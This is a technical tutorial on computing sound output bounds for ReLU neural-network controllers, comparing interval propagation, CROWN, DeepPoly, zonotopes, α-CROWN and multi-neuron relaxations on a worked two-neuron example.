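# Tight Overapproximation of ReLU Networks for Verifying Neural-Network Controllers under Input Uncertainty

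## ReLU controllers, input sets and output bounds

Neural-network verification means proving statements about every output a trained network can produce for a given set of inputs. It matters most when a network controls a machine. Engineers have trained networks to drive cars, fly drones and choose avoidance turns for aircraft, where a wrong command can cause a crash. Testing a network on many sample inputs gives some confidence, but it can't cover the infinitely many possible inputs. Researchers can instead compute an overapproximation, a set guaranteed to contain every command the network can give, and check that everything in the set is acceptable. An overapproximation usually also contains some commands the network never gives, and much of the research aims to keep that surplus small.

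Much of this work concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### From measurements to commands

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies ReLU. The sum before ReLU, bias included, is the neuron's pre-activation, z. For a whole layer at once:

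z = W h + b, then h′ = max(0, z)

Here h holds the previous layer's outputs (for the first layer, the network's input x), and h′ holds the outputs passed to the next layer. Training fixes the weights W and the biases b. The last layer normally omits ReLU so the network can output negative numbers. A map of the form W h + b is called affine, meaning linear plus a constant shift. The network therefore consists only of affine maps alternating with max(0, z).

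*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. For the input (1, 2), the first hidden neuron computes −1×1 + 4×2 + 5 = 12, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes 3×1 − 8×2 + 6 = −7, which ReLU changes to 0. The output is −0.5×12 + 1×0 + 2 = −4.

Neural-network controllers are often small by current standards. One in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) has three hidden layers of eight neurons, with 177 parameters in total, and imitates a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. A cruise-control network from the benchmark set in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) has five layers of 20 neurons. It takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to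 the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used more than 2 GB of lookup tables, which a later design replaced with 45 ReLU networks totaling about 3 MB. Clavière and colleagues describe the controller as having three stages. The first converts positions into a distance and an angle and rescales them. The second is the network, which outputs five scores, one for each possible turn advisory. The third picks the advisory with the lowest score. Bounding the controller's commands requires propagating the set of possible values through all three stages.

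The physical system that the controller acts on is the plant. Write s(t) for the plant's state at step t (positions, speeds and so on), π for the controller and f for the plant's dynamics. If the controller receives the state without sensor error, the two together obey

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)))

This is the closed loop: the state determines the command, and the command helps determine the next state.

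### A network with two neurons

Two inputs and two neurons are enough to show most of what makes bounding difficult. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
u = max(0, z1) + max(0, z2)

The input set is the set of inputs for which one wants a bound, here the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The exact output set is the set of values of u that inputs in the square produce.

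We can find it from the signs of z1 and z2. A neuron passes on a positive pre-activation unchanged and otherwise outputs zero, so once the signs are known, the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) states the general result for any depth: for a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, every pre-activation and the output are affine functions of the input, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function that is affine on each of these polyhedra.

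In the example, the two diagonals of the square are the lines where z1 or z2 equals zero. They cut the square into four triangles.

| Sign of z1 | Sign of z2 | Corners of the triangle | Formula for u | u at those corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2·x1 | 0, 2, 2 |
| + | − | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| − | + | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2 | 0, 2, 0 |
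| − | − | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

An affine function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so the last column shows that u always lies between 0 and 2. Along the line x2 = 0, u increases continuously from 0 to 2 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, so the exact output set is the interval [0, 2].

Each of the two ReLUs can output 2, but their sum cannot reach 4 because they share their inputs. The first, z1, reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where z2 is 0, and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where z1 is 0. A bounding method that does not account for this dependence will give an upper bound above 2.

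Both neurons here are unstable, meaning their pre-activations can be negative or positive within the input set. A stable neuron's pre-activation keeps one sign. Stability depends on the input set as well as the network. If we shrink the square to 0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, both pre-activations stay between 0.2 and 1.4, so both neurons are stable. The network is then u = 2·x1 on the smaller set, and evaluating this at x1 = 0.6 and x1 = 1 gives the exact output range [1.2, 2].

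In practice, the true range of a pre-activation deep inside a network is rarely known, so a tool classifies neurons by the lower and upper bounds it has computed. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a neuron counts as active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is zero or less, and unstable otherwise. A loose bound can therefore make a neuron count as unstable even though the sign of its pre-activation never changes. With U unstable neurons there may be up to 2^U sign patterns to consider, so each neuron that tighter bounds make stable halves this worst case (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). The running example has four patterns, but a single ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, and listing the pieces one by one, as in the table above, is impractical if more than a modest share of those neurons are unstable.

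### Verified, falsified, unknown

An overapproximation method is sound if the set it computes contains every possible output. The set is tight if it is only slightly larger than the exact one. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, calls an interval δ-tight if its lower end is within δ of the true minimum and its upper end is within δ of the true maximum.

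*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two neurons at the start of a larger example. Its method bounds the sum of the two ReLUs by [0, 3], which is sound, but the upper bound is 1 above the true maximum.

Suppose the specification, the property to be proved, is that u never exceeds 3.5. Every true output lies in [0, 3], so we know the network meets the specification even if we don't know its exact output range.

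If we lower the limit to 2.5, the interval [0, 3] no longer proves the specification, because it contains values above the limit, such as 2.8. The specification is still true, since the network never outputs more than 2.5, but the bound is too loose to show it. If we lower the limit to 1.5, the interval again extends past it, but now the network does violate the specification, because it outputs 2 at (1, 0). The interval alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so the correct verdict in both is "unknown". A verdict of "unsafe" would be wrong when the limit is 2.5.

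Tools usually check this by computing a margin. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes expressing the specification as a function that must be positive and minimizing that function over the larger set. A positive minimum certifies the network, and any other minimum is inconclusive. With the function "limit minus u", the minima for the three limits above are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

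Changing a result from "unknown" to "unsafe" requires a counterexample, an input from the input set whose output violates the specification. For the limit of 1.5, the point (1, 0) is a counterexample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the verifier α,β-CROWN for use in control. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients toward a violation, and computes bounds if it finds none.

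*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a method as complete if it proves every true specification. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, under which a complete solver never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when a violation exists. A complete method would settle whether the limit of 2.5 in the example holds, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Under the survey's conventions, an incomplete solver may return "violated" merely because its oversized set leaves the permitted region, so "violated" is a weaker claim there than "falsified" is in α,β-CROWN.

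The field's annual competition builds these distinctions into its scoring. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the tool claiming a violation must submit a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network on it. One entrant, Agate, had a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and it ended with 955 incorrect results and a score of zero.

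SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entrant in the same competition, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds over the whole input set without splitting it, and returns "unknown" if they do not suffice. In the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 specifications, against the winner's 1,982. Some of that gap may come from benchmarks on which SuperSimple produced no results, but the gap is much wider for proofs than for counterexamples. Simple methods find most of the violations that anyone finds, and better bounds are needed mainly for proofs.

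### Why simulation does not settle the question

Testing runs the network, or the whole closed loop, from many chosen starting points. Any violation it finds is real, but finding none proves little. In the running example, the limit u ≤ 1.99 is false, but only about 0.25% of the input square violates it, so a tester who draws 100 inputs at random has roughly a 78% chance of missing the violation. Testing the corners would find it in this case, but in a larger network the worst input can be anywhere.

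Sampling also produces a set of outputs, but that set may leave out possible outputs and so is not a bound. An overapproximation errs only by including impossible ones. The competition entrant SobolBox estimates output ranges by sampling and optimization, and reports that a specification holds when the estimated range satisfies it. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". That description seems fair, since the competition credited SobolBox with 204 of these answers and recorded only two incorrect results. However, nobody knows the correct answer to most competition problems in advance, so a false "holds" is discovered only if another tool finds the counterexample.

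Verification tools still make heavy use of simulation to find violations. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, a tool for closed-loop analysis, starts by simulating random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats it with sound set computations to confirm the violation. If none does, CORA attempts a proof.

### Bounds on commands and claims about crashes

Everything proved so far about the example concerns a single execution of the network, whose output lies in [0, 2] for any input in the square. The literature calls such properties open-loop. They are useful on their own because a bound on the output can rule out out-of-range commands before anyone builds the machine. Dutta and colleagues point out that such commands can lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limits.

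Whether the machine stays safe is a different question, because it depends on the plant and on many successive commands. Clavière and colleagues address it by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach within a time horizon. If the set contains no erroneous state (for ACAS Xu, one with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart), the loop is safe over that horizon. The logic is the same as for the interval [0, 3], and it has the same weakness. If the set is too large and includes an erroneous state, the check is inconclusive. Tightness matters more here because any excess in the set of commands enlarges the next set of states.

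ACAS Xu shows that networks can satisfy an open-loop property and still be unsafe in closed loop. One much-studied open-loop property is that the networks advise a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observe that such properties do not prove the system safe, because a proof would also have to cover how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise a second later. They analyzed the closed loop and found encounters that end in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

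Suppose the output u of the two-neuron network is a car's acceleration. The proof that u stays between 0 and 2 correctly guarantees that the car never accelerates harder than 2, but also that it never brakes.

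## Bounding one neuron at a time: intervals and linear relaxations

We found the exact range [0, 2] in the example by working through every sign pattern, which takes too long for most networks. Faster methods go through the network one neuron at a time and replace ReLU at each unstable neuron with a simpler approximation that covers every value the neuron can produce. Each replacement discards some information about how the neurons depend on their shared inputs, and the methods differ mainly in how much they discard.

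### Interval propagation

The simplest method keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. Take a neuron with weights w_i and bias b, whose i-th input lies between p_i and q_i. If w_i is positive, the weighted sum is smallest when that input equals p_i. If w_i is negative, the sum is smallest when the input equals q_i. Write w_i⁺ for max(w_i, 0) and w_i⁻ for min(w_i, 0). The pre-activation then lies in the interval [l, u], where

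l = b + Σ (w_i⁺ p_i + w_i⁻ q_i)

u = b + Σ (w_i⁺ q_i + w_i⁻ p_i)

ReLU never decreases as z grows, so the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These limits go into the same calculation for the next layer.

From here on, u denotes the upper bound on a pre-activation, as in most of the literature. To avoid a clash, we write r1 = max(0, z1) and r2 = max(0, z2), so the output of the two-neuron example is r1 + r2.

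With x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, the formula puts both z1 and z2 in [−2, 2]. Both r1 and r2 then lie in [0, 2], and their sum lies in [0, 4]. The upper limit is twice the true maximum because the sum is computed only from the two intervals, which don't record that r1 and r2 depend on the same inputs.

This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic, and it gets worse with every layer. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured it on six published networks whose inputs could vary over intervals 0.02 wide. Interval propagation gave an average output width of 4.70 on a network of three layers with 50 neurons each, and 1,089 on a network of four layers with 1,024 neurons each. A method that tracks each neuron's dependence on the inputs reduced these widths to 0.62 and 1.20.

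### The triangle around ReLU

Tracking that dependence requires a linear formula for each neuron's output in terms of its pre-activation z. A stable neuron's output is already linear, either z or 0, so only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need an approximation.

On a graph, ReLU runs along zero from z = l to z = 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The curve bends upward, so the straight line between its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u), never falls below it. That line has slope u/(u − l), which gives the upper bound

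max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For a lower bound, any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do:

max(0, z) ≥ a·z

When z is positive, a·z is at most z, and when z is negative, a·z is at most 0.

The slopes a = 0 and a = 1 give the two extreme lower lines. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU curve on this range (a set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points). The upper line is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where it allows an output of −ul/(u − l) although the true output is 0. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1 and the largest gap is 1.

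We can give the triangles to a linear-programming (LP) solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear inequalities. The solver can use both lower lines of every neuron, while faster methods keep only one. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both could make the number of constraints explode as the analysis proceeds. In the example, r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ z1, r2 ≥ 0 and r2 ≥ z2 already give four lower bounds on the sum: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. With k unstable neurons there would be 2^k.

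### Carrying the lines back to the inputs

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps one upper and one lower line per neuron. So does DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues. Both start from the quantity of interest and work backward through the layers, a procedure known as back-substitution. For the upper bound in the example:

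r1 + r2 ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1) = 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2

Now substitute z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The two x2 terms cancel, leaving

r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The cancellation lowers the bound from 4 to 3. It happens because the method writes everything in terms of x1 and x2 before substituting any numerical bounds.

In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), the rule for a lower bound replaces each neuron in the expression with its lower line if its coefficient is at least zero and with its upper line otherwise, repeating until only network inputs remain. For an upper bound, the choice reverses. The final step, finding the extreme of a linear function over a box, uses the same formula as interval propagation. Other input sets have closed formulas too. For inputs within p-norm distance ε of a point x0, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*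 (2026), which applies DeepPoly to networks that encode data for transmission, gives the maximum of A·x + b as A·x0 + b + ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The larger network in which Singh and colleagues use these two neurons shows back-substitution through a second layer. Let s = r1 + r2 and d = r1 − r2, and let the output be v = max(0, s) + max(0, d) + 1. Since s is never negative, max(0, s) is just s. The difference d lies in [−2, 2], so max(0, d) ≤ 0.5·d + 1. Then

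v ≤ s + 0.5·d + 2 = 1.5·r1 + 0.5·r2 + 2

Replacing r1 and r2 by their upper lines gives 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2 + 4, which equals x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 and is at most 5.5. The true maximum is 5, and plain intervals give a bound of 7. Stopping one layer early and substituting the limit of 2 for both r1 and r2 would give a bound of 6.

### Which lower line?

The upper line needs no choice, because the line through the two ends is the best one. The slope of the lower line is free, and it matters. With the same slope a for both neurons, the example gives

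r1 + r2 ≥ a·z1 + a·z2 = 2a·x1 ≥ −2a

With a = 1 the lower bound is −2, and with a = 0 it is 0, which is exact. Both are sound.

CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope a by a rule of thumb, taking whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines. This gives a = 1 if u is larger than |l| and a = 0 if it is smaller. In the example u and |l| are equal, and the two methods break the tie differently. CROWN (Zhang et al.) sets a = 1, which gives [−2, 3], and DeepPoly (Singh et al.) sets a = 0, which gives [0, 3]. The results differ only because of this tie-break, so they don't show that DeepPoly is the tighter method.

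No rule that chooses a from l and u alone can be right for every specification. Suppose the specification is that the output is never less than 2·x1. This is true because r1 ≥ z1, r2 ≥ z2 and z1 + z2 = 2·x1. To prove it, we need a lower bound of at least 0 on r1 + r2 − 2·x1. The lower lines give (2a − 2)·x1, whose minimum over the square is −2(1 − a). Now a = 1 proves the specification and a = 0 fails because it gives a bound of −2, although the neurons and their ranges are the same as before.

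Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as variables to optimize, an approach now known as α-CROWN. Each unstable neuron gets its own slope, and the method looks for

max over α of [ min over x of L(x, α) ]

where L is the linear lower bound that back-substitution produces and α is the list of all slopes. The inner minimum has a closed formula. For the outer maximum, the method computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, takes a small step uphill and clips any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. With separate slopes a1 and a2 in the example, the lower bound on r1 + r2 is −2·max(a1, a2), so the steps push the slopes toward zero and the bound toward 0. The search may end at a poor choice of slopes, but it can't end at an unsound one. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a user can stop the search at any time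 and keep the best bound found so far.

### Zonotopes

Zonotope methods track dependence on the inputs in a single forward pass. They represent each quantity as a central value plus multiples of error terms e1, e2, …, each between −1 and 1. If two neurons depend on the same input, their expressions share an error term, and adding or subtracting the expressions can cancel it. A zonotope is the set of points that such expressions describe as the error terms vary.

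Affine maps leave the expressions exact, and only unstable neurons cause a loss. For these, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose ReLU between two parallel lines, both with the slope λ = u/(u − l) of the upper line. The lower one passes through the origin. The vertical distance between them is −ul/(u − l). Calling half of this distance μ, Singh and colleagues replace the neuron by

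λz + μ + μ·e_new

where e_new is a new error term. They also prove that, among zonotope approximations that change only this neuron's expression, this one covers the smallest area on the graph. Their system is called DeepZ.

In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. Both neurons have λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. Each gets its own new error term:

r1 = 0.5·(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

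r2 = 0.5·(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

r1 + r2 = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The terms with e2 cancel. What remains ranges from 1 − 2 to 1 + 2, so the bounds are [−1, 3].

The upper bound matches CROWN's because both use the same upper line. The lower bound matches what back-substitution gives with a = 0.5, because a zonotope's lower line must have the same slope as its upper line. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, imposes the same restriction on back-substitution, and CROWN's main improvement was to remove it. On an image classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified input changes 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took 16.7 seconds per image compared with Fast-Lin's 9.0.

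The example also shows that area is only a rough guide to tightness. The zonotope strip, the region with a = 0 and the region with a = 1 all have area 4, but they give lower bounds of −1, 0 and −2, respectively. When u and |l| differ, the better of the two single-line regions always has a smaller area than the strip.

Always using a = 0 can give loose bounds. Szász and Bánhelyi tried something close to this, with separate lower and upper functions for each neuron and a lower function of 0 for every unstable one. On the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average output width was 124, compared with 1.20 for their zonotope-like method. Part of the difference probably comes from carrying the two functions forward, which misses cancellations that back-substitution would find. But a lower function of 0 also discards the lower bound's dependence on the inputs, which later layers can't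 recover. Implementation affects the width too. A second, algebraically equivalent version of the zonotope-like method gave a width of 9.35 on the same network. A likely reason is how the code stores coefficients and rounding errors.

### What each method costs

In a network with m layers of n neurons each, interval propagation uses every weight once for each limit, so the number of operations grows as m·n², as it does when running the network. On a graphics processor, the largest network in Szász and Bánhelyi's test took 0.9 milliseconds with intervals and 4.6 with the zonotope-like method.

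A single backward pass also takes little computation. Li and colleagues compare it to computing a gradient. CROWN needs many passes because the lines for each hidden layer require l and u for every neuron in it, and each of those limits needs its own backward pass. Zhang and colleagues put the total computation at O(m²n³). Even so, they computed bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

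For a zonotope, the work per neuron is proportional to the number of error terms, and every unstable neuron adds one. The total work is of the same order as CROWN's if most neurons are unstable, and much lower if few are. DeepZ took 133 seconds on average for a network with 88,500 hidden neurons.

| Method | Bounds in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [0, 4] | About two runs of the network |
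| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [−1, 3] | One forward pass, with one more error term per unstable neuron |
| CROWN, a = 1 | [−2, 3] | A backward pass for every neuron's limits |
| DeepPoly, a = 0 | [0, 3] | As for CROWN |
| α-CROWN | [0, 3] | Repeated backward passes, one round per gradient step |
| LP with full triangles | [0, 3] | One linear program for every limit |
| Exact range | [0, 2] | Up to 2^k cases for k unstable neurons |

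Xu and colleagues report that optimizing the slopes on a graphics processor can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program (LP). They also replaced the LP solver with α-CROWN inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. On their deepest network, the average time per problem fell from 2,855 seconds to 82, and the share of problems that ran past the one-hour limit fell from 54% to 1.6%. Their version also processes many cases at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounds.

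These calculations are small for controllers. For the cruise-control network, which has five layers of 20 neurons, m²n³ is only 200,000. Settling for intervals on a network of that size makes little sense unless the calculation has to run a very large number of times.

### How a loose bound spreads

Every relaxation depends on l and u, and after the first layer those limits come from earlier relaxations. A loose limit in one layer therefore loosens the lines in the next, which loosen the limits after that.

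Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, prove that a narrower range always gives a triangle that fits inside the triangle for the wider range. Suppose a neuron has the range [l, u] and a better calculation narrows this to [l′, u′], which still contains zero. The new upper line equals ReLU at z = l′ and z = u′, and the old upper line is at least as high at both points. Since both lines are straight, the new one never exceeds the old one between those points. The lower lines z and 0 don't depend on the range.

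A loose bound loses more precision when it makes a stable neuron appear unstable. If we add the neuron t = max(0, 3.5 − r1 − r2) to the example, its true pre-activation range is [1.5, 3.5]. With the CROWN or DeepPoly upper bound of 3 on r1 + r2, the computed range starts at 0.5, so the neuron is stable and t equals 3.5 − r1 − r2 exactly. With the interval bound of 4, the computed range starts at −0.5, so the neuron counts as unstable and gets the upper line 0.875·(4 − r1 − r2).

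Suppose the next layer adds the outputs, as t + r1 + r2. The true value is always 3.5, and the tighter range is enough to prove this. With the interval range, the upper bound becomes 3.5 + 0.125·(r1 + r2), which back-substitution can only bound by 3.875. All of this error comes from one early bound, since the later steps are the same.

This also explains how α-CROWN found tighter bounds than an LP solver with full triangles in an experiment by Xu and colleagues. If the ranges [l, u] are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the solver, so α-CROWN can at best match it. In the experiment, the LP solver used fixed ranges from an earlier calculation that took less compute. α-CROWN recomputed the ranges as it adjusted the slopes, and the narrower ranges made its triangles smaller. When Xu and colleagues gave the improved ranges to the LP solver, its bounds became slightly tighter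 than α-CROWN's.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In the table above, the upper bound is 3 for every method that uses the triangle, including the LP solver. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both pre-activations equal 1 and both true outputs are 1. The triangles allow each output to be 1.5 at that point, for a sum of 3. Better slopes can't lower this bound, because the slopes affect only the lower lines.

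Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that the same limit applies to every method that encloses each ReLU, as a function of its own pre-activation, between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. The triangle is the tightest such enclosure, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than a linear program (LP) that uses full triangles and whose neuron ranges are all computed with LPs of the same kind. α-CROWN can beat an LP that starts from loose ranges, but not one whose ranges are all the tightest that triangles allow.

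Salman and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU networks, the best bound from dual methods equals the best bound from the triangles. This part of the result is less obvious because dual methods never replace ReLU by a triangle. They keep the exact ReLU equations but penalize violations, and then search for the penalty weights that give the best bound.

Salman and colleagues measured this ceiling to see whether it is low enough to matter. They solved the linear programs for every neuron of several image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of their measures was the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one permitted change to the pixels. A verifier gives an upper bound on the robust error because it counts every image it cannot certify as an error. The table shows results for networks with two hidden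 layers of 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits.

| Training | Permitted change per pixel | Robust error according to an exact solver | Upper bound from the best triangle LP | Upper bound from a fast method in the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

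The results include ranges because the exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish. For the first two networks, even after years of computing, the best possible triangle bound is much closer to the fast method's answer than to the true value. On the third network, even the fast method comes within four percentage points of the true value, because that network's training penalized loose bounds.

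In a second test on ten digit images, Salman and colleagues compared the largest change the methods could certify with the smallest harmful change an attack could find. For networks without relaxation-based training, the certified change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one the attack found. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which does not always find the smallest harmful change.

These measurements come from image classifiers with hundreds of inputs. The theorem also applies to a controller with five inputs, but the experiments didn't measure the gap for one that small. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier may be a problem for some applications and not for others. Training clearly affects the gap too, so an engineer who can retrain the controller has another way to reduce it, even with a better bounding method.

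The barrier applies only to methods that treat ReLU as a function of one number, z, so there are several ways around it. Salman and colleagues list splitting unstable neurons into cases and accounting for interactions between neurons in the same layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one neuron at a time, but it relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together, so the bounds can depend on each of the neuron's inputs and not only on their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm gave better results than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

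This idea happens to work perfectly on the running example. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, both 0 and x1 + x2 are at most 1 + x2. Therefore

r1 = max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

By the same argument, r2 = max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives r1 + r2 ≤ 2, the true maximum. A method subject to the barrier cannot derive either inequality, because x2 cannot be recovered from z1 or z2 alone.

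This example is unusually favorable, though, because its neurons take their inputs directly from a box in which x1 and x2 vary independently. In a deeper layer, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which rarely vary independently. A relaxation that uses only the separate limits of each input will again allow combinations that never occur.

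## Tighter bounds from relations between neurons

The triangles give an upper bound of 3 in the example because they allow r1 and r2 to equal 1.5 at the same time. r1 is 1.5 at (1, 0.5) and r2 is 1.5 at (1, −0.5), but no input in the square gives both values. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately can't exclude this combination, since each of its ReLU inequalities involves only one neuron.

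The missing information is a relation between the pre-activations. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2. Together these limits say that

|z1| + |z2| ≤ 2

On a graph with z1 and z2 as axes, the possible pairs fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The separate ranges [−2, 2] describe a square with twice the area, including the impossible corner (2, 2) that gave the interval bound of 4. Now max(0, z) equals (z + |z|)/2, so

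r1 + r2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2

This is the exact upper bound. Unlike the earlier derivation, this one needs only limits on z1 + z2 and z1 − z2, which a tool can compute at any layer by back-substitution.

### Joint relaxations of small groups

In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues use these same two neurons to introduce k-ReLU, which relaxes k neurons of a layer together. It first bounds every sum a1·z1 + … + ak·zk whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 and not all zero. The resulting 3^k − 1 inequalities, or eight for a pair, enclose the possible pre-activations in a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides). In the example, the polytope is the diamond.

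The method then cuts the polytope into up to 2^k pieces, one for each sign pattern. On each piece, each output is either always 0 or always z, so no approximation is needed. The method then computes the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex set containing them, in the space of pre-activations and outputs. The flat sides of the hull give linear inequalities, which the method passes to an LP solver along with the rest of the network.

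For the pair in the example, one of these inequalities is

2·r1 + 2·r2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2

We can check the inequality at the corners of the four pieces, which are the center and the four corners of the diamond. The left side is 0 at the center and 2 at the other four points, so the inequality holds everywhere on the diamond. Substituting z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 1, the bound derived above.

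The gain carries over to later layers. In the example from Singh and Ganvir's group, the next neuron computes r1 + 2·r2, which never exceeds 4. The triangles give an upper bound of 5, even with an LP solver, while the joint relaxation gives 4.

On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that encloses the outputs. It was 4.5 × 10^14 with separate relaxations, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The differences are so large partly because volume multiplies the widths of all ten outputs. The interval for a typical single output is about five times narrower with pairs, and eight times narrower with triples, than with separate relaxations.

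Computing the hull for a group of neurons can be slow. A group of k neurons requires the hull of 2^k pieces in 2k dimensions, and exact hull algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the dimension. The number of possible groups also grows quickly, and a layer of 50 neurons contains 19,600 groups of three. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems. It selects a limited number of overlapping groups, usually of three to five neurons. It adds the outputs to each group's description one at a time, which keeps most of the hulls in fewer dimensions, and replaces exact hulls with slightly larger ones that can be computed in polynomial time. It can process up to 100 times as many groups as earlier methods, and it verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks. It also analyzed a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

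More joint constraints don't always help when time is limited. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tests two ways of adding joint bounds to the verifier Marabou. The first covers nearly all unstable neurons. The second runs for at most ten rounds, and in each round it picks two or three neurons from one layer whose separate relaxations seem to loosen the output bounds most. Both compute the joint bounds once, before Marabou starts splitting the problem into cases. With a limit of 235 minutes per query, Marabou solved 202 of 344 queries with separate relaxations, 94 with joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons, and 301 with joint bounds for the selected neurons.

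The selective version wasn't always best. On one of the six networks, it solved 29 of the 36 queries, while the version with nearly all neurons solved all of them. On many easy queries, plain Marabou finished first because its looser bounds were enough. Most of the test networks used activation functions related to ReLU, such as leaky ReLU, so the exact counts may not carry over to ReLU controllers.

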